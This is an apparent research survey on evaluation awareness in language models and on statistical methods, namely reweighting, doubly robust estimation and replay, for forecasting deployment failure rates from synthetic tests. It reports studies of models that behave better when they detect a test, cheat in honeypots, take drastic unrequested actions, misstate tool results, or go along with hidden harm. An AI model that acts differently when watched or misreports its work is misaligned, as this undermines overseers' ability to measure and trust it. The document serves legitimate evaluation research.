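Asking a model whether a prompt is a test doesn't settle whether it noticed this on its own. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model may identify a test when asked about it without having noticed while answering the original prompt. A model may also notice without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and the AUC was above 0.7 for every model. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it.

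Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Experiments that changed a model's awareness directly found larger effects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its tendency to mention tests. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they removed remarks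 about being tested and fell when they inserted them.

These experiments suggest that tests make models look better than they are, but tests can also make them look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the evaluation was measuring. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

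A newer model seems more sensitive to a general statement that it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a single task and a few days' work. If every prompt in an evaluation set contained a cue with the same effect, no reweighting of the prompts could recover the 34% rate.

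Company reports don't always include what an evaluator would need to correct for this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The published results show little or nothing about how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

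The most direct test is to run the same prompts in several versions and compare the failure rates. One version can leave the prompt unchanged, another can remove suspected cues, and others can state that the prompt is a test or name what it measures. The results from Hsu and Arnesen suggest that saying the prompt is a test is not enough, so the comparison should include a version that names what is being measured. A difference in failure rates shows that behaviour depends on the cue, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that it does not, since the model may have recognised the test in every version.

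### Realistic prompts in unrealistic conversations

Many evaluations score whole conversations or long coding sessions, but a check on individual prompts can pass even when the conversations look nothing like real ones.

The 2026 prompt-generator experiment mentioned at the start illustrates the problem. It used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and any tools, and another responds as it would to a real user. The researchers wanted more realistic audits for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily. They showed a language model many real WildChat prompts, each paired with a short description, so that it could write similar prompts from new descriptions. The auditor could then request prompts from this generator.

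They ran ten audits of up to 30 turns in each of five scenarios. A judge model compared these audits with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was vulnerable or in an unusual situation. Using the generator raised the rate at which the judge mistook the audit's first prompt for the real one from 23% to 47%, but it did not raise the rate for whole transcripts.

The judge's reasoning helps explain why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still cited neat story arcs and harmful subject matter. The subject matter is a less reliable clue, because the judge also treated real conversations about harmful situations as suspicious. Story arcs rarely led it to make that mistake.

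Small differences between individual messages also add up. Suppose a classifier can tell one synthetic message from a real one with an AUC of 0.52, which is too close to chance to detect with a small sample. If the messages are independent and the scores are normally distributed, the AUC for a conversation of 20 messages is 0.59. The tested model reads all 20 messages, so the evaluator should run the check on whole conversations too.

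The weights should use only what comes before the response being scored. A user might write "that's wrong" because the model has just failed, so a weight based on complaints would depend partly on the outcome the evaluator wants to estimate. Later turns can still help show whether simulated users react as real ones do.

### Cues from the task and from the environment

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The task may be suspicious, as when the model is asked to help weaken a safety measure, or the environment may be, as when a tool returns obviously invented output.

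The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, built a simulation of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. They had a language model summarise the task in each of their colleagues' real sessions with the assistant, then ran the same tasks in the simulation, so any remaining difference from the originals came mainly from the environment. Most models did worse than chance when asked to pick the simulated session out of a pair, and the best was right 62% of the time.

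They also used the simulation for scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research. The models still identified these as tests, often because the situations were more sensitive than ordinary coding work. But the models often mentioned the possibility of a test, then did the task and reasoned as if the situation were real.

Reweighting can't correct for an unconvincing environment, because the environment affects every synthetic prompt. Suspicious tasks are less of a problem if real users send them too. Souly and colleagues argue that the model would then have similar suspicions in deployment, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. Reweighting can bring such tasks to their correct share. But if users almost never give the model an opportunity for sabotage, the correct weight for those scenarios is close to zero, and failures in them barely affect the weighted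 failure rate. The evaluator should report results for those scenarios separately.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods meant to make the simulations themselves more convincing. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool output. A copy of the tested model criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. DISH runs the tested model inside real agent software such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt and tool definitions match deployment.

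The table shows how often the tested model ranked an audit as more realistic than a real transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

| Tested model | All audits: before | With critique refinement | Coding audits: before | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
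| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

DISH and critique refinement both helped, but every model still identified most audits. For DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. On coding audits, combining the methods worked better than using either alone. Some of the gain from critique refinement may not appear on other measures, since copies of the same model selected the messages and later judged the transcripts. However, other models scored how often the tested models mentioned being tested, and that also fell.

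Ahlqvist and colleagues then repeated the institute's comparison by starting audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions. Even with the task held fixed, neither method alone reached a rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. With older models, Souly and colleagues had found their simulation nearly indistinguishable from real use, so a good result for one model may not hold for its successors.

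More realistic audits also produced different failures. In the original audits, GPT-5.5's misbehaviour consisted largely of drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. These became rarer because the realistic audits seldom created the situations that had triggered them. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it went along with harm hidden in routine work. Reweighting the original audits could not have revealed this, because they contained too few requests with hidden harm.

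### Repeated templates and prolific users

The usual checks treat prompts as independent, but one user may send hundreds. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 deployment prompts come from one user, all about health, and 60% of the other 1,500 are also about health. The sample is then 70% health, as in the two-topic example. If the evaluator assigns prompts to folds at random, every fold contains about 100 from this user. The reweighter and the check classifier both get deployment data that is about 70% health, so the check passes. If the user leaves the next month, the health share falls to 60% and the true failure rate falls from 3.8% to 3.4%.

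Keeping each user's prompts in one fold exposes the problem. A reweighter trained without the prolific user weights the synthetic prompts so that 60% are about health, but the fold with that user has a much higher share. The evaluator could also limit how many prompts each user contributes, but this would move the result from the failure rate for an average prompt towards the rate for an average user.

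Templates cause a similar problem in the synthetic set. Suppose every vague health question in the set is a variant of one template about headaches. The check can pass because vague health questions have the right total weight, but the model's failure rate on headache questions then stands in for its failure rate on all vague health questions. Recalculating the failure rate with each template left out in turn shows how much the result depends on any one of them.

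The effective sample size doesn't account for this repetition. If 10,000 prompts come from 200 templates, and the variants of a template nearly always pass or fail together, the set is at most about as informative as 200 independent prompts. To get a more realistic figure, the evaluator can add up the weights within each template and apply the formula to the 200 totals.

Information can also leak from the deployment sample into the synthetic set. An evaluator who finds a gap may show some deployment prompts to a generator and ask for similar ones. Comparing the new set with those same prompts will make the match look better than it is. The final check needs prompts from users whose messages were not used to generate the synthetic set.

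Repetition can make a check fail unnecessarily as well. If a sample of $n$ prompts contains $k$ from each user, and the classifier's scores for prompts from the same user have correlation $\rho$, the sample is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 20 prompts from each of 100 users and a correlation of 0.3, 2,000 prompts are worth about 300. For a synthetic set with an effective sample size of 500, this raises the standard deviation of the AUC from 0.014 to 0.021. An AUC of 0.535 would look like a clear mismatch under the first figure but could easily be chance under the second. To avoid such false alarms, the evaluator can run the significance test on one prompt per user and one per template, at the cost of a smaller sample.

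Splitting folds by template also stops a check classifier from recognising prompts by incidental wording, such as the name of an invented clinic that appears in many variants.

### A few prompts with most of the weight

As discussed under overlap, a few heavily weighted prompts can determine the failure rate. The check classifier can't detect this, because the features match deployment traffic equally well whether the model passes or fails those prompts.

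Large weights also make the check less sensitive. If they reduce the effective sample size to 50, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.041 with 2,000 independent deployment prompts. An AUC of 0.56 would then be consistent with chance. If that were the true AUC of the best possible classifier, the estimated failure rate could be off by up to 12 percentage points.

An evaluator can check whether a few prompts dominate the result by reporting the share of the total weight held by the ten heaviest prompts, then recalculating the failure rate with each of them removed in turn. If the rate changes much, the set needs more prompts of those kinds. Running the same prompt many times is a poor substitute for adding similar ones, because it measures only how consistently the model answers that one prompt.

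### Traffic that changes after the sample

A check compares the synthetic set with past traffic, which may differ from what users send later. In the two-topic example, if the health share rose from 70% to 80%, the true failure rate would rise from 3.8% to 4.2%, but the old weights would still pass every check against the old sample.

Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt rather than changes in users' prompts. Other possible causes include news events, new third-party tools, privacy settings and the time of year.

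The evaluator can measure the change in traffic directly by training a classifier to tell two months of deployment prompts apart. If the classifier separates them easily, weights from the first month are probably out of date. Updating the weights takes little work when the new prompts resemble ones already in the synthetic set, because the model's answers to that set already have scores.

A new model creates a harder problem, since users may send it tasks that the old model couldn't do. The earlier traffic doesn't contain these prompts, so a check against it can't show that they are missing from the synthetic set. The evaluator can only write likely examples in advance and repeat the comparison soon after release.

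### When a failed check doesn't matter

Stronger check classifiers also detect more of the harmless differences discussed earlier, such as capitalisation and punctuation. If these differences don't affect the model's behaviour, the weighted failure rate can be correct even when the check's AUC is 0.95.

Li and colleagues asked six models to judge whether real coding sessions with different assistants came from evaluations. All six rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The assistant's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. The effect remained after the researchers had the judging model rewrite up to nine of the last messages.

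The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares whole conversations. If the deployment sample contains replies from the old model and the synthetic set contains replies from the new one, a check classifier may detect little more than a change in writing style. Running a second check on the users' messages alone reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because users respond to what the model writes.

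To test whether a difference is harmless, the evaluator can edit it out. For example, a program could convert several hundred synthetic prompts to lower case and remove their final punctuation. If the model fails about as often on the edited prompts as on the originals, the evaluator can make the same edits to both the synthetic and the deployment prompts and retrain the check classifier. If the AUC is still high, the classifier is detecting some other difference.

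In the derivation of the AUC limit, only differences related to failure affect the error, so a more targeted check is to compare predicted failure rates. The evaluator trains a model on the scored synthetic prompts to predict failures from the full text, then applies it to prompts from both sources. If the average predicted failure rate is 4.5% for deployment prompts but 3.8% for the weighted synthetic set, the weights probably fail to correct for a difference that makes failures more likely. Punctuation would barely affect this comparison unless it helped to predict failures. The model can't learn about causes of failure that never occur in the synthetic set, so the evaluator still needs to read the deployment prompts that least resemble the synthetic ones.

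## Checking the weighted failure rate against real outcomes

The goal of matching the synthetic set to deployment traffic is an accurate failure rate. An evaluator can test the predicted rate directly by scoring the model's answers to a small random sample of real prompts and comparing the two failure rates.

### Scoring a small sample of real prompts

In the two-topic example, the weighted estimate is 3.8%, but the true rate is 5.9% if real users write vaguer health questions and the model fails on 8% of them. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 of the 2,000 deployment prompts at random, runs the model on them and finds 22 failures, or 5.5%. The gap of 1.7 percentage points could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 1.6 points. Scoring all 2,000 prompts would only reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points, because the weighted estimate from 1,000 synthetic prompts is also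 noisy. A useful comparison therefore needs a larger synthetic set as well as more scored real prompts.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. If the model fails 35 times in 100,000, a sample of 400 has an 87% chance of containing no failures.

The sample of real conversations has to be random, because conversations that users reported, for example, contain far more failures than ordinary ones. The same grader should score both the real and synthetic sets, with the source of each conversation hidden. Even then, agreement between the two failure rates doesn't prove that the grader is right, since a grader that misses half of all failures will miss them in both sets.

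### Combining weights with a model of the outcome

An evaluator can also use scored prompts to improve the estimate. The first step is to train an outcome model, which predicts the probability of failure, $\hat m(z)$, from a prompt's features. Averaging its predictions over the deployment prompts gives a failure rate without any weights. The weights then correct the outcome model's errors:

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{dep}}}\sum_j \hat m(z_j) \;+\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\big(y_i - \hat m(z_i)\big)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

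Here $j$ runs over deployment prompts and $i$ over scored synthetic prompts. The second term is the weighted average of the gap between the actual outcome and the model's prediction. Each prediction in that term should come from a model that was not trained on that prompt, or the gaps will look too small.

Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is right. The table shows this for the two-topic example, where the true rate is 3.8%. The wrong weights come from the underconfident classifier and are 0.61 for coding and 1.87 for health. The wrong outcome model predicts failure rates of 1.5% for coding and 3% for health, instead of the true 1% and 5%.

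| | Weights alone | Combined, correct outcome model | Combined, wrong outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Wrong weights | 2.7% | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The 3.1% is the average prediction for deployment traffic plus a correction for the outcome model's errors. The average prediction is 30% of 1.5% plus 70% of 3%, or 2.55%. The outcome model is 0.5 percentage points too high on coding and 2 points too low on health. The wrong weights give coding 56.7% and health 43.3%, so the correction is 0.58 points. With the correct weights it would be 1.25 points, which brings the estimate to exactly 3.8%.

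With unlimited data, and weights $\hat w$ scaled to average 1, the error is

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}} - R = \sum_z p_{\text{syn}}(z)\,\big[\hat w(z) - w(z)\big]\big[m(z) - \hat m(z)\big].$$

Each term multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the outcome model, so it is zero if either error is zero. If both errors are small, their product is even smaller.

This formula assumes that similar prompts fail equally often in both sources. If users' health prompts fail 8% of the time, every entry in the table is too low, because the scored prompts are all synthetic. The evaluator can fix this by taking the scored prompts in the second term from deployment traffic. If the evaluator picks them at random, they all get a weight of 1, and no classifier is needed.

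Suppose the 400 scored real prompts include 136 on coding, with 1 failure, and 264 on health, with 21. An outcome model trained on the synthetic set would have predicted 14.56 failures among them. The actual total of 22 is 7.44 higher, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. Adding this to the average prediction of 3.8% for all 2,000 deployment prompts gives 5.7%. The sample's own failure rate, 5.5%, is slightly lower because the sample happened to contain too few health prompts.

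The standard error is still about 1.1 points because topic explains only about 2% of the variation in which prompts fail. A better predictor of failure would reduce the standard error more, such as a score for each real answer from a judge model that takes little compute to run.

Robotics researchers use the same correction to combine simulated and real trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) built a simulated copy of each real scene, ran the robot's control software in all the copies, and tested it in a random subset of the real scenes. They then used the average gap between paired real and simulated results to correct the average over all simulations. The resulting intervals were about as tight as those from real trials alone, with 20% to 25% fewer real trials. The intervals are valid for any sample size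 if scores have known limits and the real scenes are a random sample. In one case, the simulation differed too much from reality to help.

An evaluator could pair prompts in a similar way by having the generator rewrite each sampled real prompt and scoring the model on both versions. The average difference would measure how much the generator's wording changes the failure rate when the task stays the same.

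### When both models are wrong

Simulations of synthetic survey panels show how much the outcome model can matter. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) study companies that ask language models to answer surveys in place of consumers. In the simulations in their September 2026 revision, everyone on a list of people has an answer from a language model, and some also answer the survey themselves. The aim is to estimate the average human answer over the whole list.

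Weighting alone uses only the people who responded and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to respond. The combined estimate adds a model that predicts human answers. Tigre and Souto ran each setting 2,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true average, which should happen in 95% of runs.

| Simulated setting | Wrong weights alone | Combined: wrong weights, correct outcome model | Combined: correct weights, wrong outcome model | Combined: both wrong |
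|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 2.9% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| Concept shift | 4.3% | 93.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability sampling | 2.5% | 88.2% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| Answers missing at random | 94.8% | 92.6% | 99.9% | 81.3% |

Under covariate shift, the estimate that used only wrong weights was off by 0.267 on average. Adding a correct outcome model reduced this bias to 0.0001, but adding a wrong one left it at 0.265, and the interval missed the true value in 99% of runs. In the concept-shift setting, the language model's answers differ systematically from those of similar people, which the combined estimate could correct for because it used real human answers.

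The last row is an exception. When answers were missing for reasons the known characteristics explain, weighting alone had a bias of only 0.060, and its intervals were wide enough to contain the true value despite that bias. The combined estimate removed the bias, but its intervals were slightly too narrow. In all four settings, coverage fell below 95% when only the outcome model was correct, so double robustness does not guarantee accurate intervals even when it protects the estimate.

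Li also found that the combined (doubly robust) method tolerates poor weights. Using the estimated probabilities made the weighted estimates much less accurate but barely changed the doubly robust estimates.

The weighting model and the outcome model can easily be wrong for the same reason. If both use only a prompt's topic, neither can account for false premises, and combining them will not help. Scoring a random sample of real prompts avoids this problem because the evaluator knows the correct weights and doesn't have to estimate them.

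No choice of models helps if the outcome determines which answers are available. When people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given, Tigre and Souto's combined estimate had a bias of about 0.23 and its intervals almost never contained the truth, even with both models correct. They found the same pattern in real survey data after hiding some of the human answers. The intervals contained the truth 94.7% to 96.7% of the time when known characteristics determined which answers they hid, but only 0% to 4.2% of the time when the answers themselves did. An evaluator would have this problem if users were more likely to share conversations that went well.

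The paper's first version reported that a different combined estimator removed 93% to 99.6% of the bias in a political survey. Tigre and Souto later withdrew this result as evidence because the correction term cancelled out algebraically and the results came mostly from the average of the small human sample. An evaluator can check for this problem by reporting the plain average of the scored real prompts next to any combined estimate. If the two always agree, the synthetic set may be contributing nothing.

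### Google's keyboard study

Google has fitted weights directly to live results. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked on models that correct typing errors on phones. Their test set contained sentences from the web with grammatical errors and simulated typos, and scores on it did not match the results of live A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. These tests measured, among other things, how often users clicked on a correction and how often they accepted it.

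The researchers could not read users' messages, so they used two language models of about 8 million parameters each. One had trained on public web text. The other was a copy that had trained further on what users typed, by a method in which the text stays on the phone and the finished model has a mathematical limit on what it can reveal about any user. For each correct sentence $y$ in the test set, $S_p(y)$ and $S_f(y)$ are the average log likelihoods per word under the public model and the fine-tuned one. The weight is

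$$w(y) = 0.01 + 1.99\,\sigma\big(\theta_f S_f(y) + \theta_p S_p(y) + \theta_b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. Every weight therefore lies between 0.01 and 2.

The researchers chose the three $\theta$ values using results from 10 models that Google had already tested on users. For each model, they computed a weighted test score based on the share of sentences for which a judge model accepted at least one of the top three corrections. They then used a straight line to predict each live metric from this score. They chose the weights and the lines together to minimise the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty that kept the average weight near 1.

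They compared the learned weights with equal weights and with an older filter, which kept a sentence only if the fine-tuned model gave it a higher probability than the public model did and the sentence was not too unlikely overall. The table gives the squared errors in units of 0.00001, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| | Equal weights | Older filter | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
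| 10 training models, total | 15.1 | 14.1 | 11.9 |
| Training models, each left out in turn | 5.26 ± 2.76 | 4.23 ± 2.42 | 3.99 ± 3.15 |
| 5 validation models | 0.35 ± 0.42 | 5.44 ± 7.10 | 0.21 ± 0.26 |

The learned weights had the smallest error in every row. On the validation models, their average error was 41% below that of equal weights, but the spread is larger than the difference, so five models are too few to establish an improvement. The older filter did better than equal weights on the training models but about 15 times worse on the validation models, which shows that such comparisons can be unstable.

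The validation was also weaker than a forecast. The live metrics for the five new models were on a different scale, so the researchers kept the weights fixed but fitted new lines, leaving out one model at a time. This tests whether the weighted score rises and falls with the live metric, but not whether it predicts the right level, which an evaluator would need to tell a 2% failure rate from a 4% one.

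These weights are not density ratios, although both can be calculated from the two small models' log likelihoods. A density ratio would depend only on the difference between the models' average log likelihoods per word, multiplied by sentence length. The fitted values were $\theta_f = 40.64$, $\theta_p = -30.44$ and $\theta_b = -1.59$. Because $\theta_f$ and $\theta_p$ are not equal and opposite, the weights depend on more than that difference. For example, if two sentences of equal length average −2 and −3 per word under the fine-tuned model, and each averages 1 lower under the other model, their density ratios are equal but their weights are 2.0 and 0.30.

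A classifier's weights are meant to reproduce the mix of real prompts, while Google's weights are chosen to predict live metrics, whether or not they match that mix. Google's weights can therefore partly compensate for other differences between the test and real use, such as users ignoring corrections of minor typos. But good predictions don't show that the mix is right, and the weights may stop predicting well when the product changes. Google's method also requires live results from several earlier models.

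Zhang and colleagues later trained a model on a data mixture they had partly selected with the weights. In live tests, this model improved key metrics by 2.47% to 7.18% over a model trained on the older data. The improvement reflects the new training data and procedure as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of failure rates against the rates measured after release. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or claiming to have finished a task. After release, the same grader checked the new model's replies to users.

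The team registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the replay software and revised the forecasts, but no one on the team had looked at the outcomes yet.

They compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the gap was narrower, with the replay correct in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%).

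The replay also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts did for six of nine kinds of disallowed content. The p-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The other baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The replay did not beat this baseline. It scored better on 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates were good forecasts. The replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

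The table shows some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting doubtful facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

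The replay predicted a threefold rise in false statements about tools, which a forecast based on the previous rate would have missed. But it also predicted a fall in the calculator behaviour, whose rate tripled, and its estimate was too low by a factor of 21. The previous rate would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. Evaluators should also compare a reweighted synthetic evaluation with the previous rate. If it is no more accurate for behaviours that have changed, it has little value as a forecast.

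### Separating the prompt mix from the environment

After the release, Williams and colleagues traced the sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users. Any difference between the two replays came from the change in conversations. If GPT-5.4's failure rate in the replay of its own traffic still differed from its real failure rate, the difference came from the replay environment, such as search tools that behaved differently.

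The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the production software.

Weights cannot correct this kind of error, because the environment affects every prompt. Even perfect weights could have corrected only the part of the largest errors that came from the change in conversations, which was the smaller part. But the mix of prompts probably matters much more for a synthetic set, because replayed conversations already come from real users of a similar product.

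An evaluator could separate the errors in a weighted synthetic evaluation with three failure rates for the same model:

1. The weighted rate on the synthetic set, say 3.8%.
2. The rate on a random sample of real prompts, replayed in the test environment, say 4.4%.
3. The rate in production on the same kind of traffic, say 6.6%.

The overall estimate is then 0.58 times the true rate. This 0.58 is the product of 3.8/4.4 = 0.86, which reflects the prompts and their weights, and 4.4/6.6 = 0.67, which reflects the test environment. Here, improving the weights would fix less than improving the environment. The calculation is worth doing even when the overall estimate looks right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

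### What reweighting WildChat could have fixed

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each of three models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

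*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* by Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extends the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The rates ranged from about one in 100,000 to several in 100, so this accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to forecast a rate closely.

Forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, because the average error over all eight misalignment categories, six of which are agentic, was only 3.6-fold.

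Neither study reweighted WildChat to match recent traffic, so the possible gain is uncertain. If weights had made the conversations fully representative, the average error should have fallen from 2.44-fold to about 1.75-fold, the error measured with recent traffic. Reweighting would not have removed the remaining error, because both replays had the same problems with the environment.

Weights could have corrected some of the known differences:

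- **Short conversations.** About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages. If the share in current traffic were 40%, these conversations would need a weight of 0.60 and longer ones a weight of 1.82. The effective sample size would still be about 75,000.
- **Greetings.** In 3% of the sample, the user only said hello. Weights could reduce this to the current share.
- **Topics.** Weights could also adjust the balance between, say, writing and health questions.

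WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had few of today's tools. Reweighting them cannot add requests to work through a folder of files or run a task in the background. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from those old models, and a user who has just read a weak answer from GPT-3.5 may write a different follow-up from one who has read an answer from GPT-5.4.

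Weighting would also have made the rarest failures harder to estimate. In the replay on recent traffic, the forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, 100,000 WildChat conversations would contain one or two examples, and the estimate would depend on whether their weights were 0.6 or 1.8.

Ranking models may require less precision. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on models from four companies and had a judge model look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published results from Anthropic's synthetic audits, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure general quality, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures.

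### When replay is the better choice

For a company with its own traffic and an automated grader, replay is usually better than reweighting. It needs no classifier, no choice of features and no assumption that synthetic prompts resemble real ones. It also needs fewer scored answers for the same precision. In the two-topic example, scoring about 390 replayed prompts would give similar precision to scoring 1,000 weighted synthetic ones, without the risk of wrong weights.

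Reweighting still makes sense when answers to real prompts are hard to score, as in the BigCodeBench example. It may also be the only option if privacy rules let an evaluator count the topics of users' prompts but not run the prompts through a new model.

Replay works less well when a model acts on outside systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of a user's files, and an untested model should not get access to the live versions. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge mistook the imitation for the real session in only 11.6% of pairs. After they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.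 Outsiders would find this hard to repeat because the copied code and read-only access exist only inside the company.

Replay also misses failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This is also reweighting, but the weights are known because the evaluator decides how often to sample each group.

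Suppose a filter flags 1% of logged prompts as risky, and the model fails on 1% of flagged prompts and 0.001% of the rest. The overall failure rate is about 11 per 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about one failure. If the evaluator instead takes 5,000 prompts from each group, the flagged half should contain about 50 failures. Flagged prompts get a weight of 0.02 and the others 1.98. This estimate is much more precise, unless the filter misses a kind of failure. A single failure among the unflagged prompts would add about 20 per 100,000 and nearly triple the estimate.

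Academic researchers, government institutes and rival companies generally can't replay private conversations, and a developer launching its first product has none to replay. Standard reweighting doesn't solve either problem because it also needs a deployment sample, though it needs only the sample's features. A developer could share those features, or a table of how common each combination is, so that outsiders could compute weights for their own synthetic sets. A model like Google's small fine-tuned one might also help, since it can score how typical a sentence is of users' typing without anyone seeing their messages.

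Outsiders still couldn't check their forecasts unless the developer published failure rates from production. They also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.
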